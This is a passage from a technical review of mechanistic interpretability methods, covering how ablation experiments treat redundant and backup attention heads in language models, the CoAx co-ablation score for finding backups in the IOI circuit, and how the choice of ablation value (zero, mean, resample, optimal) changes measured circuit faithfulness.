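| Previous token, induction | In sequence | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token, S-inhibition | In sequence | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction, S-inhibition | In sequence | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| S-inhibition, name mover | In sequence | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Duplicate token, induction | Parallel | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Aghilar and colleagues interpret the high synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads as a sign that they work together to suppress competing tokens. But Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads feed into the S-inhibition heads, and such a chain would produce the same score. The only parallel pair in the table behaves like an OR gate, which makes sense because both heads detect that a name has occurred before.

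*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar case in a medical language model, AlphaMed-8B. Ablating a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons together did 24% less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone. The paper calls this redundancy and notes that the finding rests on one unreplicated measurement. A chain could also explain the result if the heads feed the neurons.

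For an OR gate, the overlap is undefined because there are no failures to condition on. In the earlier example where one head was enough, the overlap was 0 because on some prompts only one head fired. Two components that the model never uses also give an undefined overlap, but the joint ablation distinguishes them from an OR gate. An ADDER can also look like an OR gate. If each branch contributes 1 to a total margin of 2, removing one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right and the damage shows only in the margin.

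### Averages that hide routes

With two routes, the average damage is 0.5 from ablating either branch alone and 1 from ablating both, so the interaction is zero. An ADDER whose branches contribute 0.5 each gives the same averages, as does a model that works as an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Failure overlap distinguishes the two routes from the mixture of gates, since it is 0 for the routes and 1 for the mixture.

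A researcher can tell two routes from an ADDER by comparing the damage from the two ablations on each prompt. With two routes, each prompt loses its whole margin under one ablation and none under the other, whereas with an ADDER every prompt loses part of its margin under both. The gate classification by Chen and colleagues could mislabel two routes as an ADDER, because both routes have an average effect under noising and under denoising and would therefore count as ADDER edges.

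In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that ordinary circuit searches merge routes. They mixed addition problems with a task that requires remembering which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit in the table contains the top 5% of edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
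|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the last row might miss this and think that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They compared circuits from different versions of a task, such as active and passive sentences, in 136 pairings across three models. In 43 pairings, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86, only one did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. Both failed in the other seven, all in IOI and the boxes task, and only these pairings are evidence for clearly separate mechanisms.

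*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives some reason to expect less variation. Across six tasks and five models, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within most tasks. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so this consistency may come from general-purpose components that every circuit includes. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it. The routes may therefore share heads and MLP blocks but use different neurons.

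Two routes through the same heads could also differ in the signals they carry. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped IOI prompts in four languages by the components and signals involved. The prompts separated first by sentence template, then by language.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their edge scores before searching for a circuit in each group. This takes little extra computation because the usual methods already produce a score for each prompt before averaging. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which need further testing.

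### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the problem with OR gates to overdetermination, an old difficulty in the philosophy of causation. Ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual theory, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one rock would not have saved the bottle, so by this test neither rock was a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination more generally as any case in which something counts as a cause under a theory but fails this "but-for" test.

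Mueller gives the example of two neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, that both promote country names. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, removing either neuron may change very little. Prompts with only one kind would show that both neurons matter, so Mueller recommends more varied data. He also recommends both ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it isn't. This extends noising and denoising to prompts that have no matching corrupted version.

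Backup components work like preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Mueller writes that a simple ablation will find the first cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is partial. If backup B restores 60% of what component A contributed, removing A loses 40% of that contribution, removing B loses nothing, and removing both loses all of it. If B restores everything, removing A alone also loses nothing, and the results match those of an OR gate. Recording B's output would distinguish the two, because ablating A changes the output of a backup, while in an OR gate B already makes the same contribution before the ablation.

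Mueller objects to missing a few components in exchange for a faster search because the errors would be systematic. A model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would consistently overlook the more redundant kinds.

It isn't clear how common the problem is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He added that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each can be detected. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small are possible examples, but a search may leave out an edge because its effect is small, even if it isn't zero.

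### Chains that don't carry through

A graph can have edges from A to B and from B to C even when A does not affect C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same thing can happen with two heads. Suppose A lowers the margin by 2 and also activates B, which raises it by 2.

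| Ablation | Effect on B | Damage to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Inactive | 0 |
| Remove B | Inactive | 2 |
| Remove both | Inactive | 0 |

A affects B, and B affects the margin, but ablating A does not change the margin. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output would include B and leave out A. The graph would then not show why B was active.

Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's conditions for guaranteeing that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. One sufficient set requires that A can bring about every value of B, and that every path from A to C passes through B. In a transformer, a single head or neuron will rarely meet the second condition, because the residual stream carries A's output past it. The whole residual stream after a layer could meet it, but would explain little as a node because it combines the outputs of all earlier components. Mueller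 therefore recommends treating each edge as a claim about its two endpoints only.

Mueller shows what researchers can miss, using a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The published graph included a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a sequence" but had no edges leading into it. He repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the predicted token, and found layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers, and layer 2 features for increasing sequences. The new graph also had features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect how often citations appeared in the data. Keeping local connections like these explains more of the computation but can make the graph too large to read.

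### Number of ablations

Testing every combination of components would solve the problem of overdetermined causes, but this is practical only for very small circuits. The table gives the number of ablation runs each strategy needs per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

| Strategy | Runs for n heads | Runs for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head alone | n | 144 |
| Noise and denoise each head | 2n | 288 |
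| Build a set of ten heads by greedy search | 10n − 45 | 1,395 |
| Ablate every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 |
| Ablate every subset | 2ⁿ | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

It is practical to ablate every pair of heads but not every pair of edges. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, which would take six days per prompt to test at a thousand ablations per second. Aghilar and colleagues needed about 21 minutes on one processor to test all 1,024 combinations of ten heads on 30 prompts with five random seeds. Each additional head doubles the time, so the same test on all 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take about 2.6 years.

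Finding local connections takes fewer runs than finding overdetermined causes. A single run with one component ablated shows how every later component responds, so 144 runs, one per head, cover all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. These runs measure total effects, which include influence through other components. Isolating the direct effects takes more runs.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It first removes the component whose removal does the most damage, then repeatedly removes whichever remaining component does the most further damage. This suits partial backups, because the first removal exposes them. It works less well on an OR gate, where removing either branch alone does no damage, so the search has no basis for starting with either.

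Another option is to remove a known circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, after finding circuits that distinguish living things from objects. The second search, which used EAP-IG, found only circuits with faithfulness close to zero. This is evidence against a strong, compact backup that EAP-IG could find. The search could still have missed a backup that shared early edges with the original circuit, because removing those edges would also have removed the backup's input.

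## How does removing one branch expose another?

### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues also found the backups in the IOI circuit by removing a known mechanism and searching again. Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do the same job, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found the eight backups, which behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

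Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

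A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, and its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. In tests on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. This is unexpected, because an ablation can also damage later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large.

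Some of the difference came from other attention layers. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The rest came from late MLP layers. Many of these normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

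Ablating a layer can leave the output unchanged because later layers either replace its missing contribution (self-repair) or cancel the contribution when it is present (erasure). McGrath and colleagues illustrate both with an output y = x + f, where x is the layer's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is the response of later layers. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Under erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. Only self-repair requires the circuit diagram to include a second branch that can supply u.

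Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from neurons that erased less after the ablation, much like the late MLP layers in Chinchilla. Another part came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, normalisation scales up everything that remains, including what other components wrote in favour of the same token. A component's contribution can therefore grow after an ablation even if its output is unchanged.

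### The CoAx score

Wang and colleagues found the backups by measuring direct effects on the margin between two names, which works only when the researcher knows what the backups should write. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a more general procedure called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks all other components by how much their effect on the output grows when S is removed.

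Let z(M) be the vector of logits after ablating a set of components M, and z(∅) the logits of the unaltered model. For each candidate u, CoAx measures two effects:

- with S present, δ(u) = z(∅) − z(u)
- with S removed, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u)

Each effect has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2, so the method needs a way to summarise its size. Gong and colleagues use

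E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

and pᵢ is the probability that the unaltered model assigns to token i. E is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and changes nothing else, E is 0.25 when "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0099 when it has a probability of 0.01. Adding the same amount to every logit gives an E of 0, as it should, since the softmax ignores such a shift. The weights in this formula make up the Fisher information matrix of the model's prediction, so the measure is called Fisher-weighted. For small changes, half of E is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.

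The CoAx score is the difference between the two sizes:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

Subtracting the intact effect keeps heads that matter with or without S from dominating the ranking. A component that only passes on S's output gets a negative score, because removing S leaves it with nothing useful to pass on. If S is one branch of an OR gate, the other branch gets a positive score, even if its own output never changes.

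The score depends on the size of an effect but not its direction. A head that does more harm once S is removed can score as highly as one that does more good, and a head whose effect reverses from w to −w scores zero. Showing that a high-scoring head repairs the behaviour requires another experiment.

For each prompt, the procedure needs two ablated runs per candidate, plus one run with only S removed. GPT-2 small, with three heads in S and 141 candidates, therefore needs 283 runs per prompt. With 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

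### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a component with no role at all. Their construction has a backup B, an irrelevant component N, and an output of the form

logits = rest + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, b is B's activation, and w is the change in the logits that produces the behaviour. B and N both have an activation of 1, and N does not appear in the formula.

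While the primary set is present, the bracket equals 1 for any b, so ablating B changes nothing and the gradient of the logits with respect to b is zero. The same is true of N. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals b, so B supplies all of w. Ablating B then eliminates the behaviour, while ablating N still has no effect. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rate B and N as equal. CoAx gives B a score of E(w) and N a score of zero.

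The result covers only measurements of one component at a time. Relations to other components could still reveal B, for example if B fires on the same prompts as the primary set or has weights that copy names. B is also an extreme case, since the IOI backups are partly active in the intact model, where together they contribute 0.57 to the margin.

### Adding up all the interactions

Gong and colleagues' other proposition concerns the change in u's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u). The previous section defined the interaction between two components as their joint damage minus their two single damages. For a larger set T, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the interactions within all smaller subsets:

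I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) δ(A), summed over every subset A of T

where δ(A) = z(∅) − z(A). The proposition states that

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = the sum of I(R and u) over every non-empty subset R of S

The proof uses the fact that the joint effect of any set equals the sum of the interactions within it. The conditional effect δ(u | S) is the joint effect of S and u together, minus the joint effect of S. Every interaction that doesn't involve u appears in both terms and cancels, leaving u's own effect, δ(u), plus every interaction that links u to one or more members of S. Subtracting δ(u) gives the result.

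Suppose two primaries, P and Q, each add 2 to the margin, and a backup, B, adds 1 only when both primaries are removed.

| Components removed | Margin | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| P | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| P and Q | 1 | 3 |
| P and B | 2 | 2 |
| Q and B | 2 | 2 |
| P, Q and B | 0 | 4 |

The interaction between P and B is 2 − 2 − 0 = 0, and so is the one between Q and B. A researcher who tested every pair would conclude that B is unrelated to both primaries. But the three-way interaction is 4 − (3 + 2 + 2) + (2 + 2 + 0) = 1. B's effect rises from 0 in the intact model to 4 − 3 = 1 once P and Q are gone. This increase equals the sum of the three interactions that involve B, 0 + 0 + 1.

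A primary set of ten components has 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own interaction with u. CoAx measures the total of these interactions without computing each one separately. But the total doesn't show which members of S the backup responds to, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel within it.

### The IOI test

Gong and colleagues ran the IOI test with zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts. S was the three name movers, and the targets were the eight documented backups. Removing the name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the heads' direct contributions changed much more.

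| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight documented backups nearly tripled their contribution, a gain of 1.11, while the other 133 heads together gained 1.17. The documented backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads. Some of the other heads' gain may come from the negative name movers, which normally lower the margin and could be lowering it less, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla.

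Gong and colleagues evaluated the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, the best score from the intact model alone | 0.665 |
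| Effect after removing S, with no subtraction | 0.758 |
| CoAx with pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

AtP* GradDrop estimates each head's effect from gradients and repeats the estimate with each layer's contribution blocked in turn. The paper's abstract gives the best intact-state score as 0.815, but its tables consistently support 0.665.

The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included six. Eight heads chosen at random would include fewer than one backup on average.

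Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, and much less from the choice of measure. CoAx still reached an AUC of 0.905 without the Fisher weighting, and applying the same subtraction to AtP* GradDrop raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. Using the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference gave 0.984, with all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

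The higher-order interactions also matter less here than in the example with P and Q. The pairwise version needed twice as many runs as full CoAx but was almost as accurate, probably because the IOI backups respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, the average damage from also ablating a backup rose from 0.046 with none removed to 0.059, 0.083 and then 0.102. Scaling down the name movers' outputs instead of removing them had a similarly gradual effect. A backup like B, which does nothing until both primaries are gone, would show no change after the first removal.

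### Possible confounders

CoAx could give a large AUC after any serious damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the output and depth in the model. With these sets as S, the average AUC on new prompts was 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing the S-inhibition heads did over four times as much damage as removing the name movers but gave an AUC of only 0.69. The amount of damage therefore can't explain the ranking, which depends on which heads are missing.

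All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that favoured late heads would also do well. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, CoAx still had an AUC of 0.909. They also repeated the test with the scaling in layer normalisation fixed at its values from the intact model, which removes one cause of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda identified. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The AUC rose to 0.983, so normalisation seems to have been making the backups harder to detect.

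The labels are a more serious problem because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing the name movers. CoAx measures something closely related to the direct effects they used, so some agreement with their labels is expected from the method alone. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin grows is closer to the original procedure and gives a higher AUC of 0.971.

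Gong and colleagues therefore compiled another set of targets without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and have weights that copy names, but contribute little directly to the margin in the intact model. Five heads met these criteria, three of them documented backups. CoAx found them with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Single ablation was bound to do badly on this test because a small direct contribution was one of the criteria. But CoAx's high score is good evidence that its success doesn't depend on how the original labels were made.

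### Co-activation against co-ablation

A simpler method does almost as well on the original labels. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates across prompts with the size of the name movers' outputs. This method requires no ablation and had an AUC of 0.93. The proof about dormant backups doesn't apply to it because co-activation is a relation between components. There is little reason to prefer CoAx based on the labels alone.

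Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, raises the same issue about groups of heads. Xu adapts a method for clustering sparse features by their co-activation, then uses ablation to test whether the resulting clusters of heads are circuits. Gong and colleagues similarly took the top eight heads from each ranking and tested whether they had the causal role expected of backups. They used three tests:

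- For the freezing test, they removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. The heads could still contribute what they normally do but could not compensate. Any further fall in the margin is the loss from freezing.
- For the completion test, they added the selected heads to a circuit without backups. They then compared how much the margin fell when they removed the name movers from this circuit and from the full model. The gap between the two falls measures incompleteness, which was 0.47 before they added any heads.
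- For the knockout test, they removed the name movers and the selected heads together. They compared the margin on each prompt with the result of removing the name movers and the eight documented backups.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Distance from documented knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
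| Effect after removing S, no subtraction | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Published labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |

Freezing the documented backups lowers the margin by 0.57, which shows that their response supports it. This loss is only about half of the 1.11 they had gained, perhaps because other components compensate again when the backups can't respond. Freezing CoAx's selection causes a larger loss, which suggests that some of its four unlabelled heads also take part in the repair.

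However, a larger loss doesn't always mean a better set of backups. The selection from AtP* GradDrop contains no documented backups but has a larger loss than CoAx's. This may be because it includes heads that normally lower the margin but lower it less after the name movers are removed. Freezing those heads would restore their full reduction of the margin. The same may be true of the co-activation set, since the negative name movers attend to the same names as the name movers and might well fire along with them.

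CoAx did better than co-activation on the completion and knockout tests. Completing the circuit with the heads CoAx selected halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24 in the full text (the abstract reports 0.75 to 0.21), and left it lower than that of the documented circuit. Using the heads that had the largest effects after S was removed gave an even lower incompleteness, 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup. A set of heads can therefore reproduce the size of the missing response without being the missing branch.

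Gong and colleagues say CoAx's selection closely matches the documented knockout, which seems too generous. The documented knockout leaves a margin of about 1.27, and CoAx's result differs from it by an average of 0.99 per prompt. Random selections are only slightly further away, at 1.24. CoAx is clearly closer when measured by the KL divergence between the predictions after each knockout, at 0.17 compared with 0.47 for both co-activation and random selections.

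Co-activation's AUC is high partly because it favours late heads. Among heads in the last three layers, its AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.909 for CoAx. Heads that respond to the same names can fire together whether they support the answer, oppose it or would replace one another, so finding out which of them take over requires removing S.

### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a comparable list of labelled backups, so Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) on three prompt templates each, making 12 cases. In each case they removed the primary set S, froze every remaining head in turn, and recorded how much the behaviour deteriorated. They then compared the ranking of heads by this loss with the ranking by CoAx score, which they had calculated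 on different prompts.

The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average was only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.20. The average was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. CoAx therefore contains some information about which heads carry the repair, but its full ranking doesn't predict them reliably. It may still be useful for a shortlist, since a correlation over all heads depends heavily on the order of heads that do almost nothing.

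Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family: three Pythia models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how well the model predicted the copy. S was the four strongest induction heads. They used each method to choose ten more heads, then removed all 14 together. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing S along with ten random heads.

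CoAx beat the random choice in every model, by a factor of 1.9 to 22.5. In five of the eight models, the ten heads it chose also did more damage than the next ten induction heads. But simpler methods did about as well overall. Averaged over the six model families, the factor was 6.7 for CoAx, 6.9 for AtP* GradDrop and 4.2 for single ablation. Without Qwen, the CoAx average falls to 3.6, while the single ablation average rises to 4.4.

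These figures may be weak evidence about backups in particular, because a head scores well on the test whenever removing it hurts the task, even if it was already important in the intact model. On IOI, Gong and colleagues rejected this kind of evidence because removing the heads selected by AtP* GradDrop did far more damage than removing the documented backups. The results on the eight models show that CoAx finds heads that matter for repeating a sequence, but not that those heads take over when the induction heads fail.

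CoAx also needs the analyst to choose S. S doesn't have to be complete. On IOI, a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, about the same as all three. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out relevant ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. In a less well understood circuit, researchers may not know which heads are unrelated, and a bad ranking could go unnoticed because they would have no labelled backups to check it against.

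## Does an ablation reveal a dependence or create it?

Researchers found the backup heads in the IOI circuit by overwriting the name movers and watching which heads changed. Overwriting a component removes the information it carried and puts another value in its place, which later components process like any other input. If a later head responds to the missing information, the ablation has revealed a dependence, but if it responds to the new value, the ablation may have created one.

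### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. A replacement value can spoof the later layers by making the prompt look like a different one. It can also conflict with the other components' outputs, producing a combination of activations that never arose in training.

The usual replacement values carry different risks. Zero may lie far outside a component's normal range. The mean lies inside the range but may be a value the component never takes. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and later layers use only the square of its output. The square is always 1, so it gives the later layers no information about the prompt. But the component's mean output is 0, so mean ablation changes the square to 0, which could do serious damage. Resampling would do no damage here, since it inserts either +1 or −1. On IOI, though, inserting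 a name mover's output from a prompt whose answer is "John" both removes the evidence for "Mary" and adds evidence for "John".

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(prediction with the component set to a, normal prediction)

The average is over the task's prompts, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. In the example with the square, a\* is +1 or −1 and the damage is zero. There is no general formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

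No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation. If the replacement is drawn at random, as in resampling, its average damage is the average over the constants that could be drawn, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Optimal ablation removes all the component's information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

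Li and Janson measured this for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the prompt, but someone has to design a suitable altered prompt for every task, and the inserted value still depends on the original sentence.

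| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation came from the value the experimenter inserted. Zero ablation also ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

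Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of backups. If later heads can fully compensate for a component when it is replaced with some constant, the component gets an importance of zero. The method measures how well the model can perform without the component, including any self-repair.

### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including the ablation value, the type of component and the token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. They then recalculated the faithfulness of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had put it at 87% by mean-ablating nodes and treating each token position separately.

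| Change to the experiment | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was only statistically significant for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for prompts in which the other name does |
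| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

Ablating edges at specific token positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues drew, and it gave a median score well above 100%. The circuit alone therefore favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, which suggests that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against that name.

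The last row has an arithmetic explanation. If the model's margin on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, dividing the circuit's margin by the model's gives a score of 10,000%. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's average, as Wang and colleagues did, limits the influence of such prompts but hides how much the scores vary. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

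Miller and colleagues also tested models whose correct circuit is known because a compiler had built them from short programs. One model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. The edge seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had compared the results of searches that used resampling with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation, and the searches appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to assume the same ablation as the searches and ran every search on edges, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

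They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that takes that decision as given. They also recommend ablating edges to test a circuit drawn with edges.

Researchers studying the same heads still use different replacement values. In 2026, Gong and colleagues used zero ablation for their IOI test, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* swaps activations between matched prompts.

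### The dose axis

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, puts all these replacement values on one scale and uses it to argue that self-repair is mostly an illusion. In its main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart with the same wording except for one fact. The margin is the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

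In each model, one or two MLP neurons carry much of the verdict. These neurons are the core. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a prompt x and a(x′) its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with any value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and the contrast is −4 when x is the true statement and +4 when x is the false one.

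| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| A dataset average of 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 reverses it. Zero ablation instead pushes the neuron further towards "false" on the true statement than the pair's real false statement does. On the false statement, it strengthens the correct signal.

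Mean ablation centres on a dose of 0 if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for a single pair can be far from 0. If another pair has activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same average of 5 gives its true statement a dose of +5. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts gives a dose of about +1, which changes little, or about −1, which is a full swap, with roughly equal probability. In the IOI circuit, heads 9.6 and 9.9 do the same job, but mean ablation put 40% of prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to +1 for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

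### Counterweights and relays

To see how a later unit responds, the experimenter changes the core and then measures the unit inside the changed model. For the true statement in the example, at a dose of +0.5, the nested intervention works like this:

1. Run the true statement with the core set to 5 and record the margin.
2. Run the false partner with the core set to the mirror value, 3, and record the later unit's activation.
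3. Run the true statement again with the core at 5, but overwrite the later unit with the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract this margin from the one in step 1.

The result, E, is the unit's contribution at that dose. E is positive when the unit supports the correct verdict and negative when it opposes it. Changing the core also shifts the margin directly, but this shift occurs in both runs, so it cancels.

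The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the unit's contribution from information that doesn't come from the core. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit, and with what sign. As the core's signal weakens, the unit's contribution rises if γ is negative, which makes the unit a counterweight, and falls if γ is positive, which makes it a relay.

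The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B, neuron 13033 in layer 27, has a constant of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. In the intact model, the line gives it a contribution of −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95, which counts strongly against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0, its contribution is −1.79, which still counts against the verdict, but less. This change alone raises the margin by 1.16, which could be mistaken for the neuron starting to support the correct verdict.

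A unit that always responds to the core in proportion should produce a straight line. In the nested intervention, the core's values in the two prompts differ by λ times their normal difference, so the unit's values differ proportionally. A backup that stays inactive until the core fails should instead produce a flat section followed by a rise.

### How well the line fits

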